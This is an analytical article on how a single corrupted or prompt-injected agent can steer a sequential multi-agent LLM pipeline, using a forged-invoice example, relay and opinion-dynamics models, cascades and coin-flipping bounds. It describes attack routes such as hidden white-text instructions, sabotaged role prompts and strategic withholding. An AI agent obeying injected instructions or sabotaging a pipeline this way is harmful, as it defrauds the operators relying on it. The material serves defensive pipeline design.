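# Security of sequential multi-agent pipelines when one agent is corrupted

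## What a sequential pipeline is and what a corrupted agent can do in it

A sequential multi-agent pipeline is a series of AI programs, called agents, that work on one task in turn, each building on what an earlier one produced. In most current systems, an agent is a large language model with a role prompt, a standing instruction that sets out the agent's job, its limits and the form of its answers. Several agents can run on the same model and differ only in this prompt. The message that one agent passes to the next is called a handoff. Because the final result depends on the handoffs, a single agent working for an attacker can spoil the pipeline's output even if all the others function properly. The severity of the damage depends partly on the agent's position in the sequence.

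A well-known example is *MetaGPT* (Hong, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023), a framework that writes software by dividing the work among five agents with the roles of employees in a company. The product manager turns the user's request into a requirements document. The architect turns that document into a system design with file lists, data structures and interface definitions. The project manager divides the design into tasks, the engineer writes the code, and the quality-assurance (QA) engineer writes tests for it. Each agent hands over its work in a prescribed format, because free conversation between models can distort information as they retell it.

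MetaGPT is not a pure chain, though, because all documents go into a shared message pool from which any agent can fetch what its role needs. The engineer can therefore read the product manager's requirements directly as well as the architect's version of them. It also runs and debugs its own code, with up to three retries. If an attacker corrupts the architect, the engineer still has a second source for the requirements, but this can help only if the engineer consults it.

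### Chain, ring and round-robin debate

*Corrupting Ties* (Chataigner, Arzaghi et al., 2026) describes a multi-agent system by a graph showing whose output each agent receives, a schedule of when each agent acts, and a rule for deriving the result from the agents' answers. These three components are enough to distinguish the common protocols.

| Protocol | Who receives whose output | Who acts when | How the result is read off |
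|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | Each agent receives its predecessor's handoff | Each agent once, in a fixed order | The last agent's answer |
| Ring | As in a chain, but the last agent's output also goes back to the first | Each agent once, then the first agent again | The first agent's second answer, in the simplest version |
| Round-robin debate | Each agent receives everything said so far | A fixed order, repeated for several rounds | A vote among the agents, or a judge's verdict |

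All of these are forms of sequential aggregation, meaning any protocol in which agents take turns updating a shared answer, total or transcript to build the result. For comparison, Chataigner and colleagues also ran a network in which five agents answer simultaneously, read one another's answers and answer again, with a majority vote after the third round. Because no agent in that network answers after the others have finished, none gains an advantage from the order.

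A system's name does not reliably show which protocol it follows. *TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of attacks on multi-agent systems, calls agents "sequential" when they take turns in a fixed cyclic order, as in the round-robin mode of the AutoGen framework. *Smarter Saboteurs, Better Fixers* (McAllister, Abdidizaji and colleagues, 2026) tests a "linear" version of MetaGPT in which each role acts only once but receives the outputs of all earlier roles. This access to earlier outputs limits what a corrupted agent can hide. If each agent receives only its predecessor's handoff, a corrupted third agent can keep the second agent's objection from the fourth by leaving it out. If the fourth agent receives the whole transcript, the corrupted agent can argue against the objection but cannot remove it.

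The rule for reading off the pipeline's result determines the last writer, which is the last agent able to change that result before somebody uses it. This agent may not be the last to act. In McAllister and colleagues' pipeline without a repair stage, the QA engineer acts last but only writes a report, so the engineer before it is the last writer of the code.

### Five agents and an invoice

Suppose a company uses five agents, A1 to A5, to decide whether to pay an invoice. Every agent receives the invoice and the purchase order behind it. A1 answers "pay" or "reject" with a short reason. A2 receives that answer and reason, forms its own verdict and passes it to A3, and so on to A5. The payment system carries out A5's verdict without further approval. An attacker wants the company to pay a forged invoice.

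This chain is built much like the one Chataigner and colleagues tested. Five copies of one model get the same task and the same case file. Each copy also receives its immediate predecessor's decision and justification, but nothing from earlier copies. Real pipelines usually split the work into different jobs. Giving all five the same job separates the effect of position from the effect of role, since a corrupted engineer may do more harm than a corrupted architect just because engineers write the code.

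Small changes to the pipeline produce the other protocols. If A5 sends its verdict back to A1, which then reconsiders its first answer and issues the final one, the pipeline becomes a ring. If all five agents speak in order for several rounds, read the full transcript each time and vote at the end, it becomes a round-robin debate.

### How an agent comes to work for an attacker

A corrupted agent produces outputs that serve an attacker or are deliberately wrong, while the other agents follow the protocol. The others do not know that it is corrupted, and it keeps its position for the whole task.

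The easiest way to corrupt an agent is through injected text. A forged invoice can contain an instruction, perhaps in white type, for any model reading it to approve payment. Kavathekar and colleagues call this indirect prompt injection. The attacker leaves the user's request unchanged and places the malicious instruction in a document, a web page or a tool's output. In the invoice chain as described, all five agents read the document, so an injection could corrupt more than one of them. The assumption that only one agent is corrupted fits best where only one agent handles outside material.

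An attacker can also tamper with the model itself. *Train Locally, Learn Together* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulates this by replacing the model behind one role with a version that lacks safety alignment, while keeping the role prompt the same. Finally, an agent's operator may be hostile. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) points to systems whose expert agents come from different companies, with no central control over what each company supplies.

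These routes give the attacker different degrees of control. An agent that is malicious only because of its prompt may return to honest work. Huang and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 agents with a sabotaged role prompt gradually lost track of the instruction to make errors and followed other agents' requests for corrections instead. A hostile operator who replaces the agent with their own program avoids this problem.

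A corrupted agent can give a false verdict, invent reasons, drop or misquote what it received, write instructions for later agents, and misuse its tools. It cannot change the order in which the agents act, rewrite their prompts, or impersonate another agent. An attacker who could do those things would control the system that runs the agents, and no arrangement of the five agents would help much.

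A corrupted agent can mislead the next agent through false reports alone. *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026) tested a short chain in which an attacker converses with a worker agent, which then reports its conclusions to an aggregator that sees neither the attack nor the original source. The aggregator was never wrong in 780 trials with an honest worker, but with a corrupted one it was wrong between 94.7% and 98.0% of the time, across five aggregator models from three laboratories. These figures describe an aggregator that had nothing to check the report against. In the invoice chain, A2 to A5 can all open the invoice themselves, so there is no reason to expect rates that high.

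### Three neighbouring problems

Published experiments on "faulty" or "attacked" pipelines often test something other than a corrupted agent. In *SoK*, a survey of 197 works on multi-agent security, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) distinguish four kinds of adversary: those who control outside content, those who act as users, those who control a participating agent, and those who control shared infrastructure. They also criticize closely related studies for using different threat models and metrics. A corrupted agent belongs to the third group, though an injection starts with control of outside content and ends with control of an agent.

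An agent can make mistakes without an attacker. Those mistakes fall on whatever cases the model finds hard, whereas an attacker picks a case that benefits them and words the error so that it will be accepted. Huang and colleagues treat "clumsy or even malicious agents" together, which is reasonable for a study of resilience but leaves open how a more careful saboteur would fare. *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2026) mixes up the two more clearly. It describes an attack in which an orchestrator, the agent that assigns work to the others, accepts one corrupted sub-agent's answer without a cross-check, and it counts this pattern in 78 recorded runs, or 53.1%. In the run it cites, the orchestrator planned four retrieval steps, carried out none of them and answered from memory, which looks like an ordinary failure. Such a run shows a gap that an attacker could use, but not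 how often an attack would work.

Someone can also alter a message on its way from one agent to another. The receiver may not notice any difference, but the sender remains honest and can correct the error when its turn comes again. Huang and colleagues simulated both corrupted agents and altered messages. Their AutoTransform tool rewrites an agent's role prompt so that the agent introduces stealthy errors. Their AutoInject tool instead puts errors directly into an agent's messages, by default into a fifth of the lines or sentences. With GPT-3.5, the altered messages did slightly more damage than the corrupted agent (a performance drop of 12.12 against 11.42). With GPT-4o, the corrupted agent did clearly more (18.22 against 11.28). A figure for one attack therefore can't be used for the other, and the gap may well depend on how faithfully the model follows bad instructions.

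The same caution applies to rings. Chataigner and colleagues replace one of an agent's answers with a prepared one and let the agent answer normally afterwards. When they replace A1's first answer in their ring, A1 still makes the final decision honestly. An A1 that stayed corrupted would also control the final decision.

Authentication between agents protects a message in transit, but *MESA* (Li, Domico and colleagues, 2026) notes that it cannot establish whether the sender has been compromised or whether the message is true.

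In the remaining case, no agent is corrupted and the user asks for something harmful. Chen and colleagues tested this with StrongReject, a collection of harmful prompts. A single aligned model gave unsafe answers in 59.1% of cases, and an untampered chain of four agents using the same model did so in 81.7%. Their experiments with an unaligned agent use the same prompts, so only the increase over the untampered chain can be attributed to that agent. Kavathekar and colleagues measure the two threats separately. With GPT-4o agents in round-robin order, a malicious instruction inside the user's query succeeded in 92% of cases, nearly twice the 48% for a single corrupted agent.

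### How to express the damage

As an invented example, suppose the company tests its chain on 100 invoices, half of them forged. With honest agents, A5 pays 45 genuine invoices and 5 forged ones, so 90 of its decisions are correct. Then an attacker corrupts A4, which now argues for payment every time. A5 pays 48 genuine invoices and 20 forged ones, and every changed decision has gone from "reject" to "pay". The same attack can be reported as 18 changed decisions, 15 more forged invoices paid, or a drop in correct decisions from 90 to 78.

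| Measure | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy drop | 90% correct before, 78% after | 12 percentage points |
| Attack success rate | 20 of 50 forged invoices paid | 40% |
| Attack success rate, counting only cases the honest chain got right | 15 of 45 forged invoices newly paid | 33% |
| Changed decisions | 15 forged and 3 genuine invoices | 18% |

A percentage point is the unit for the difference between two percentages. The fall from 90% to 78% is 12 percentage points, or about 13% of the original accuracy, and authors do not always say which they mean. The attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the system produces the outcome the attacker wants. By this measure, the honest chain already scores 10%, because it paid 5 forged invoices without being prompted to. Li and colleagues avoid this by counting an attack as successful only if the system gave the right answer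 without the attack but not with it.

Accuracy can mask some of an attack's effect. Here the attacker's push toward payment also corrected three wrong rejections, which offset some of the harm. In a chain of Gemma-4-12B models, Chataigner and colleagues similarly found that replacing A4's answer flipped up to 20% of final decisions but barely changed their measure of fairness between groups. Flip counts, however, also include the normal variation in a language model's answers. For Qwen3.5-9B, between 16% and 39% of decisions differed from one untouched run to another, depending on the task and setting, so an attack has to flip more decisions than that to show an effect.

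Which measure to use depends on what the pipeline must protect. Yang and colleagues count a loss of accuracy as a security failure only if it violates a stated property. For the company, that property is presumably "no forged invoice gets paid", so the measure to use is the attack success rate on forged invoices. The accuracy drop is a better measure of an attack by a saboteur who only wants to make the system unreliable.

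### An attacker who chooses and an attacker who cannot

Li and colleagues distinguish the criticality of a communication channel, which is the consequence if adversarial content passes through it, from its exposure, which is whether a particular attacker can get such content there. The same distinction applies to positions in the pipeline. An insider with access to all five role prompts can study the pipeline and corrupt whichever agent would do the most harm, while a supplier whose model happens to run as A2 can corrupt only A2.

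Let dᵢ be the damage that a corrupted agent does from position i, where i runs from 1 to 5. If the attacker can choose which position to corrupt, the relevant number is the largest of the five. If the attacker cannot choose, it is the expected damage p₁d₁ + p₂d₂ + … + p₅d₅, where pᵢ is the probability that the corrupted agent is at position i. When every position is equally likely, this is the plain average.

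The average and worst-case losses can rank designs in opposite ways. For example, one pipeline might lose 10 percentage points of accuracy if the attacker holds any of A1 to A4 and 90 if the attacker holds A5, while a second loses 30 from every position. The first has the lower average loss, 26 points against 30, and is the better choice against an attacker who lands at a random position, but its worst case is three times as bad. Accepting a somewhat higher average loss to make damage depend less on position, as the second pipeline does, is worthwhile if the attacker can choose the position but may not be otherwise.

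The agents are rarely equally likely to be corrupted. If only A1 opened outside documents and the others worked from its summary, an injection would most likely hit A1, and a builder would most want to know d₁.

Experiments seldom report both the maximum and the average. Chen and colleagues place their unaligned model in the role where it did the most harm, which fits an attacker who can choose which agent to corrupt. Huang and colleagues corrupt one preselected role in each system, typically the agent that writes the code or solves the problem, so their results give neither a maximum nor an average. Chataigner and colleagues try every position in the chain except A5, so in the invoice example their results would leave out the one agent whose verdict the payment system acts on.

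## Working out on paper which position decides the result

Before testing any attacks, the builder of a pipeline can rank its positions roughly with a diagram and some arithmetic. There are four steps:

1. Draw who sees what. An arrow runs from each agent to every agent that reads its output. The drawing should also show which agents can open the original material.
2. Mark who can still change the result, leaving out agents that only comment on it.
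3. Find the point at which the system takes the answer, and with it the last writer.
4. Estimate how much of a change in one agent's output survives each later handoff.

In the invoice chain, the arrows run in a line from A1 to A5, every agent can open the invoice, and the payment system takes A5's verdict. The first three steps identify A5 as the last writer, but the fourth is needed to determine how much more dangerous a corrupted A4 is than a corrupted A1.

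The drawing should show the channels that agents use during a run, because a configuration file may declare channels that no agent uses. Li and colleagues count a channel only if an agent uses its message before the system produces its output. To test how much a workflow relies on each channel, they run it without an attacker, once with the channel deleted and once with its messages replaced by empty filler, and record how far accuracy falls. In their customer-service workflow, a ranking based only on the shape of the graph placed 16.9% of successful attacks in the top tenth of channels, hardly better than a random choice (15.5%). Adding the two tests raised this to 33.9%. In their software-engineering workflow, where all agents had the full task description, even the complete ranking beat chance by only 1.2 percentage points, so it matters a good deal which agents can see the original material.

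### The relay model

Let s(i) be the output of agent i on a scale from 0 (certainly reject) to 1 (certainly pay), and let b(i) be the judgment the agent would reach from the invoice alone. Suppose that an honest agent mixes this judgment with the output it received:

s(i) = (1 − w) b(i) + w s(i−1)

A1 has no predecessor, so s(1) = b(1). The weight w, between 0 and 1, is the retention rate, the share of a change in one agent's output that carries over to the next agent's output. If w is 0.7 and A3's output rises by 0.5, A4's output rises by 0.35, since A4's own judgment has not changed. A5's output rises by 0.7 × 0.35, or about 0.25. Every handoff multiplies the change by w, so a change at position i of n is multiplied by w^(n−i) by the end of the pipeline.

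The table gives this multiplier for five agents.

| Retention rate w | A1 | A2 | A3 | A4 | A5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.29 |
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.39 |
| 0.7 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.82 |

A5's multiplier is 1 for every value of w, so making the agents more skeptical does not reduce the damage from an attacker who can choose A5. It does reduce the average damage across positions, which helps when the attacker corrupts a position at random.

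Too much skepticism also makes the final answer less precise, because honest agents then discard more of one another's work. If the five judgments had independent errors of similar size, the final answer would be about as precise as a plain average of 4.5 judgments at w = 0.7, 3.0 at w = 0.5, and only 1.9 at w = 0.3. Too much trust also reduces precision (2.2 at w = 0.9), because A1's opinion then dominates. Five copies of one model share many of their errors, so the real benefit of combining them is smaller than calculated here.

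Suppose every honest agent would score a forged invoice at 0.2, and the company pays whenever A5's output exceeds 0.5. If all five agents are honest, the final score is 0.2 and the company doesn't pay. A corrupted agent that outputs 1 adds 0.8 at its own position. After the multipliers are applied, the final score is 0.39 if the corrupted agent is A1, 0.47 if it is A2, 0.59 for A3, 0.76 for A4 and 1.00 for A5, so the company pays in the last three cases. If the forgery is better and honest agents score it at 0.4, even a corrupted A1 raises the final score to 0.54, which is enough for payment. An attacker who controls only an early position can therefore still succeed by choosing borderline cases.

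A corrupted agent can do more damage than an honest mistake at the same position, because it can also discard the input it received. If an honest A4 misjudges the invoice, its error enters the final score with a weight of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, while a corrupted A4 controls its entire output, which has a weight of 0.70. For honest mistakes at w = 0.7, the weights from A1 to A5 are 0.24, 0.10, 0.15, 0.21 and 0.30. A1 therefore matters more than A4 for honest mistakes but much less for corruption, so a test with random errors can wrongly rank the positions by how much damage a corrupted agent could do there.

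If agents have different retention rates, the multiplier for position i is the product of the retention rates of all the agents after it. Suppose A2 keeps one half of what it receives, A3 two thirds, A4 three quarters and A5 four fifths. The honest result is the plain average of all five judgments, each with a weight of 0.2. But a corrupted agent at position i moves the result by i/5, from 0.2 at A1 to 1.0 at A5, because it can rewrite the running average of its predecessors' judgments.

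For yes-or-no answers, the builder can estimate w directly by giving A4 the same invoice many times, sometimes with "reject" from A3 and sometimes with "pay". If A4 answers "pay" in 10% of the runs after "reject" and 80% of the runs after "pay", its retention rate on that invoice is the difference between the two, 0.7. An agent whose only information is the handoff, like the aggregator described earlier, will have a rate close to 1.

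### The Friedkin-Johnsen model

Sociologists have long described opinions as mixtures of this kind. Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published their model in 1990 for people who exchange opinions over several rounds, and Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, fitted it to groups of language-model agents. An agent's next opinion has three parts:

next opinion = γ × initial belief + (1 − γ)α × current opinion + (1 − γ)(1 − α) × weighted average of the neighbors' opinions

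Here γ is the agent's stubbornness, meaning its attachment to its initial belief, and α is its reluctance to move from its current opinion. Both lie between 0 and 1.

An agent in a chain reads one handoff and answers once, so its current opinion is still its initial belief and its retention rate is (1 − γ)(1 − α). With γ = 0.2 and α = 0.4, this gives 0.48. If the same agent kept rereading the same message and revising its answer, the rate would settle at (1 − γ)(1 − α) / (1 − (1 − γ)α), or about 0.71. Abedini and colleagues derive this second formula for an agent whose only neighbor is an attacker that never changes its opinion. Repetition alone raises the attacker's weight by almost half in this example, so a rate measured in a long debate will tend to be too high for a chain that runs once.

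Stubbornness (γ) matters more as the rounds go on. If γ is zero, the agent eventually settles at 1 however little it changes each round, because it keeps moving closer. Abedini and colleagues show that one agent that never changes its mind will eventually convert a whole connected group of agents that lack this stubbornness, even if it carries little weight with each of them. A chain that runs only once stops long before this happens.

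To test the fit, groups of agents worked on 200 multiple-choice questions for ten rounds, and each agent reported a probability for every option in every round. The agents did not calculate with the formula; its parameters were fitted afterwards. Across six language models, R² lay between 0.851 and 0.982, where 1 would be a perfect match. Parameters fitted to only the first seven rounds predicted the last three with an R² between 0.766 and 0.968. These results are good evidence for linear mixing as a description, though the prediction is easier than it sounds because opinions have usually settled before the tenth round. The fit supports the form of the relay equation, but it gives no value of w for a chain, because all the networks were either fully connected or stars, in which one central agent talks to all the others.

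The star experiments show that a ranking worked out on paper can match experimental results. With six agents, equal attention to all neighbors and a settled weight of 0.7, the formulas of Abedini and colleagues give an attacker at the center of a star 75% of the group's average opinion, compared with 43% in a fully connected group and 31% at the edge of a star. In their six-agent experiments, the attack success rates were 65%, 33% and 24%. The order is the same, but the sizes of the figures can't be compared because the two sets measure different things.

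### Testing the constant retention rate

If w is the same at every handoff, each additional agent should weaken a corrupted message by the same factor. *Reasoning or Rambling?* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests chains in which one model argues for a given answer, the next restates the case in its own words, and a final model decides. It measures the persuasion rate, the share of cases in which the final model adopts the answer the first one argued for.

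On factual questions, Qwen3-32B persuaded a small Hunyuan model in 54.2% of cases when addressing it directly. With Llama-3-8B between them, the rate fell to 19.6%, about 36% of the direct value. On questions of opinion, another chain through Llama-3-8B had a slightly higher rate than direct contact (65.5% against 63.9%), an increase that no retention rate between 0 and 1 can produce. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the middle model restated the argument in a style closer to the final model's.

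They also varied the length of the chain, always with Llama-3-8B at the start and DeepSeek-R1 at the end.

| Handoffs | Persuasion rate, opinion questions | Persuasion rate, factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.9% | 8.2% |
| 2 | 23.5% | 8.2% |
| 3 | 31.7% | 8.2% |
| 3, middle agents in the opposite order | 22.2% | 10.0% |
| 4 | 21.2% | 5.7% |

Neither column falls by a constant factor, and the result for the swapped order is harder still to reconcile with the model.

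If every agent had its own fixed retention rate, swapping the two middle agents would change nothing, because the rates give the same product in any order. But on opinion questions, the swap changed the rate by 9.5 points. Retention must therefore depend on which agent passes its output to which, and probably on the subject as well.

Part of the rise with length may come from the setup. In the one-handoff chain, DeepSeek-R1 reads Llama-3-8B's output directly, while in the longer chains it reads the output of a different model, which may be more persuasive. Differences between cases could also explain the flat stretch on factual questions. Suppose w is 0.4 for half of a company's invoices and 1.0 for the other half. The average w of 0.7 suggests a multiplier of 0.24 over four handoffs, but the true average multiplier is 0.51 because nothing fades on the second half. An average retention rate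 therefore understates the danger from early positions when some cases are much easier to get past the agents than others.

An attacker can also raise the retention rate by changing the form of its message. Zhao and colleagues found a persuasion rate of 46.3% when a model sent only its argument and 65.8% when it added its reasoning. Meaningless padding of the same length was nearly as effective as the reasoning (62.3%), and repeating the conclusion was more effective (70.9%). An estimate of w from ordinary handoffs may therefore be too low for a handoff from the attacker, at least until an honest agent rewrites the text.

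The relay model is still useful for a first ranking of positions if the builder tries a range of values and measures w between the actual neighbors. Measurements of decay along real chains are covered later, with the controls on what agents pass on.

### Shared transcripts and information cascades

In a chain, an early message loses influence because each agent passes on only a blend of the message it received and its own judgment. In a round-robin debate, each agent sees all earlier statements, so an early statement influences later agents both directly and through the agents it has already swayed. To compare the two, suppose that each agent in the debate speaks once, giving a weight of 0.7 to the average of all earlier statements and 0.3 to its own judgment.

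| Corrupted agent | Chain, last answer decides | Shared transcript, last answer decides | Shared transcript, average of all answers decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| A2 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| A3 | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| A4 | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| A5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.20 |

The shared transcript doubles A1's influence on the last answer and cuts A4's to a quarter. If the system averages all the answers instead of taking the last one, the ranking of positions by danger reverses and A1 becomes the most dangerous.

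Economists have a more precise explanation of why early speakers matter. In 1992 Banerjee and, separately, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch described how people may discount their own judgment after seeing what others chose. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) builds on this work. Suppose each agent gets an independent private hint about the invoice that is right 70% of the time. The agents announce their verdicts in turn. Each hears the earlier verdicts but not the hints behind them, chooses the likelier answer, and follows its own hint in a tie.

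A1 announces its hint. A2 does the same, because a hint that contradicts A1's verdict only produces a tie. If A1 and A2 agree, A3's own hint cannot outweigh their two, so A3 repeats their verdict whatever it thinks of the invoice. A4 therefore learns nothing from A3's verdict and is in the same situation, as is every later agent, which makes this an information cascade. If A1 and A2 disagree, their verdicts cancel out and A3 decides as if it were first.

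The first two hints are both right with probability 0.49 and both wrong with probability 0.09; otherwise the process starts again. A long line therefore locks into the wrong answer with probability 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.49), or about 0.16. If A1 is corrupted and always announces the wrong verdict, and the others trust it, the line locks into the wrong answer at once when A2's hint is also wrong, which has probability 0.3. With probability 0.7, A2 cancels A1's verdict and the risk returns to 0.16. The total probability of locking into the wrong answer is then 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.16, or about 0.41.

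A corrupted second speaker has the same effect. A corrupted third or fourth speaker raises the risk only to 0.26, and a fifth or sixth to 0.20, assuming that later agents ignore a lone dissenter once a cascade has begun. These figures apply to the answer that a long line of agents settles on. If the system uses only the last speaker's verdict, a corrupted last speaker can still dictate the result.

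With five honest agents, the cascade begins after two verdicts in 58% of cases, and the invoice readings of A3, A4 and A5 then no longer affect the result. Real transcripts differ from this model in two ways that have opposite effects. Language-model agents usually give reasons, so a later agent can weigh the evidence instead of counting verdicts. But copies of one model reading the same file do not have independent hints, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

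People also imitate less than the theory predicts. *Learning Through Imitation* (2026) cites Anderson and Holt's 1997 experiment as the first to document cascades, and a 2010 meta-study by Weizsäcker in which participants followed their own information more often than was optimal. This tendency gives a wrong cascade a chance to break. Experiments are needed to show whether language models share it, and those on first speakers, discussed later, have had mixed results.

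### Why positions in a ring are unequal

In a ring, every agent has one predecessor and one successor, and rotating the ring by one place leaves the graph unchanged. Measures based on the graph alone therefore cannot distinguish the positions. Li and colleagues nevertheless found large differences between channels. On their ring, altering messages from internal agents such as the supervisor succeeded about 70% of the time. Across their networks, altering messages from the customer-facing and database agents had success rates of 5% to 18%. The agents had different jobs, so the gap may not be due to position alone.

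The relay model separates the two, because all its agents do the same job. The simplest ring is a chain of six turns in which A1 takes the first and last turns. At w = 0.7, the multipliers are 0.24 for A2, 0.34 for A3, 0.49 for A4, 0.70 for A5 and 1.00 for A1. These are the same five numbers as in the chain, moved along by one place, so A1 goes from the least dangerous agent to the most dangerous. If the attacker controls only A1's first answer, as in the ring experiment by Chataigner and colleagues, the multiplier is 0.17.

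More laps do not even out the differences between positions. A corrupted agent speaks again on every lap, and its influence depends on how far its last turn is from the point where the system takes the answer. Extra laps do reduce the advantage of speaking first. A1's honest first judgment keeps 17% of its effect after one lap and 3% after two.

Both sources of inequality show up if the system averages the five agents' answers instead of taking one. After one lap, the multipliers run from 0.55 for A1 down to 0.20 for A5, because A1's message has reached every other agent and A5's has reached none. After a second lap, every position has a multiplier of 0.55 if only the second answers are averaged. The original chain has the same average across positions, but its worst case is 1.00. The second lap increases the number of model calls from five to ten.

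## What can be proved about speaking last and about rings

The relay model depends on a guess about how agents mix opinions. Researchers in distributed computing, the study of programs that cooperate by exchanging messages, have proved limits that don't depend on such a guess. Many of these limits concern collective coin flipping, in which several agents try to produce one random bit that no cheater can steer. Companies rarely need a pipeline to do this, but the task isolates the effect of the order in which agents act. Because a random bit is neither right nor wrong, honest agents can't resist a cheater by checking its work, so the cheater's influence depends only on that order and the rule for combining the bits.

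### Exclusive-or and majority

Suppose A1 to A5 each add a random bit in turn, with 1 for "pay" and 0 for "reject", and the result is the exclusive-or of all five bits, which is 1 if the number of ones is odd and 0 if it is even. Each agent only has to pass on the exclusive-or of its own bit and the handoff it received. A corrupted A5 can always get the result it wants by reading A4's handoff and choosing its bit to match. A single corrupted agent earlier in the pipeline has no influence, because the honest bits that follow make the result 1 half of the time whatever that agent does. *Fault-Tolerant Leader Election and Collective Coin-Flipping in the Full Information Model* (Dodis, 2006) uses this rule as an example of a protocol that cannot withstand even one cheater.

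Now suppose the five agents vote at random and independently, and the majority wins. A corrupted agent's vote matters only if the other four split two against two, which happens in 6 of the 16 equally likely combinations (37.5%), whatever the corrupted agent's position. If the corrupted agent always votes "pay", the result is "pay" in 11 of 16 cases (about 69%), up from half.

Under majority voting, an attacker who wants payment gains nothing from seeing the other four votes first, because "pay" is its best vote whatever they are. Changing a vote from "reject" to "pay" can turn a majority for rejection into one for payment, but never the reverse. Under exclusive-or, the best bit depends on all the others, so an agent that goes last and sees them all has full control of the result.

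Speaking last can still help a corrupted voter hide. It can vote honestly unless the others are tied, which leaves few suspicious votes on record. A voter that goes first has to vote "pay" every time to have the same effect.

### Committing to an answer before revealing it

Positions are equal in the majority vote only because no agent's vote influences another's. Agents that act one after another can preserve this independence by committing to their answers before revealing them. Each agent's software appends a long random string to the answer, runs both through a cryptographic hash function and publishes the resulting short fingerprint. Once all five fingerprints are public, the agents reveal their answers and random strings, and everyone recomputes the fingerprints to check that they match.

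An agent cannot feasibly find a different answer that fits its fingerprint, so it cannot change its answer after seeing the others. The random string keeps the answer secret until the agent reveals it. Without it, anyone could hash "pay" and "reject" and see which one matched. If the company trusts the software that runs the agents, that software can hold back all answers until the last one is in. Either way, the agents cannot build on one another's work, so both methods suit verdicts better than documents or code.

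A corrupted agent can still refuse to reveal. Suppose the result is again an exclusive-or and A5 reveals last. By then it knows the result, and if it dislikes that result it can stay silent. What it gains depends on how the others respond:

- If they count a missing bit as 0, A5 has complete control. It commits to 1 and then chooses between revealing the 1 and leaving a 0.
- If they replace the missing bit with a new random one, A5 gets its way three quarters of the time. Half of the results suit it anyway, and the new bit changes half of the rest in its favor.
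- If they cancel the decision, A5 can block a result but cannot choose one.

*An Almost-Optimally Fair Three-Party Coin-Flipping Protocol* (2021) notes that protocols that allow cancellation can keep the bias negligible against any number of corrupted agents, under a standard cryptographic assumption. If the protocol is cancelled, the company should not pay, so that an attacker who wants a forged invoice paid gains nothing by staying silent.

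Two agents that must always produce a bit cannot close this loophole completely. Cleve (1986), in *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips*, proved that in a protocol of r rounds, with one message from each agent per round, one of the two can bias the other's output by at least

ε / (4r + 1)

Bias here is how far the probability of a result is from one half, and ε is how much the probability that two honest agents agree exceeds one half. If honest agents always agree, ε is 1/2 and the minimum bias for r rounds is 1/(8r + 2). That is 10 percentage points for one round, 1.2 for ten rounds and 0.12 for a hundred.

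The attacker in the proof only has to quit at the right moment. At every point in the protocol, each agent has a default, which is the bit it would output if the other stopped responding. The two defaults are independent before any messages are sent and agree by the end, so at some point one more message must make them more likely to agree. The attacker follows the protocol to such a point and checks its own default. If that bit is the one it wants, it sends one more message and quits. Otherwise it quits immediately. *From Fairness to Full Security in Multiparty Computation* (2021) shows that even an attacker who may quit only in one round fixed in advance can achieve half of Cleve's bias.

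More rounds can reduce the bias. Cleve also describes a protocol in which two agents repeat a version of commit-and-reveal r times and take the majority of the resulting bits. Withholding one reveal shifts the balance by at most one, so the bias shrinks in proportion to 1/√r. *Tighter Bounds on Multi-Party Coin Flipping via Augmented Weak Martingales* (2021) credits Moran, Naor and Segev with a two-agent protocol whose bias shrinks in proportion to 1/r, as fast as Cleve's bound allows.

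The bound extends to larger groups only if at least half of the agents are corrupted, so it does not apply to five agents with one cheater. They can use secret sharing, in which each agent splits its bit into five pieces so that any three reveal the bit but any two reveal nothing about it. If A5 then refuses to reveal its bit, the other four can reconstruct it.

### Electing the agent that decides

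Without cryptography, the limits are stricter. *Collective Coin Flipping, Robust Voting Schemes and Minima of Banzhaf Values* (Ben-Or and Linial, 1985) founded the study of this case. In its model, everyone hears every message, and the cheaters have unlimited computing power and speak after the honest agents in each round. Ben-Or and Linial found that dictatorial rules, where one vote settles everything, are the most sensitive to cheaters, and that some rules withstand them significantly better than majority voting.

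No rule in this model completely removes the influence of cheaters. Dodis reports a theorem by Goldreich, Goldwasser and Linial that if n honest agents reach some outcome with probability p, then some group of b agents can raise that probability to at least p^(1−b/n). For a fair coin and five agents, one of them a cheater, the bound is 0.5^0.8, or 57.4%.

The theorem holds for any protocol with random moves and no secret messages, so it also applies to language models that sample their answers. If an honest pipeline of five agents would pay a particular forged invoice in 10% of runs, then whatever the design, a corrupted agent in at least one position can raise this to 16% or more. The theorem assumes that the corrupted agent always finds the most effective message, which a real attacker may not manage. If honest agents would never pay the invoice, the theorem doesn't guarantee the attacker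 any success.

One way to get close to this limit is to elect a leader, which then flips the coin alone. Michael Saks proposed a simple election in 1989, known as baton passing:

1. A1 starts with the baton.
2. The holder passes it to an agent chosen at random from those that have not held it yet.
3. Each new holder does the same.
4. The last agent to receive the baton is the leader.

A single cheater among A2 to A5 becomes leader with probability 1/4, the same as if it were honest. It can choose a successor only after receiving the baton, and if any agents are left to choose from, it cannot be the last to receive it. A corrupted A1 can never become leader.

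Two cheaters can help each other, because a corrupted holder can always pass the baton to an honest agent and thereby eliminate it. Let f(s, t) be the probability that a cheater wins when an honest agent holds the baton and s honest agents and t cheaters have not held it yet. Then

f(s, t) = s/(s+t) × f(s−1, t) + t/(s+t) × f(s−1, t−1)

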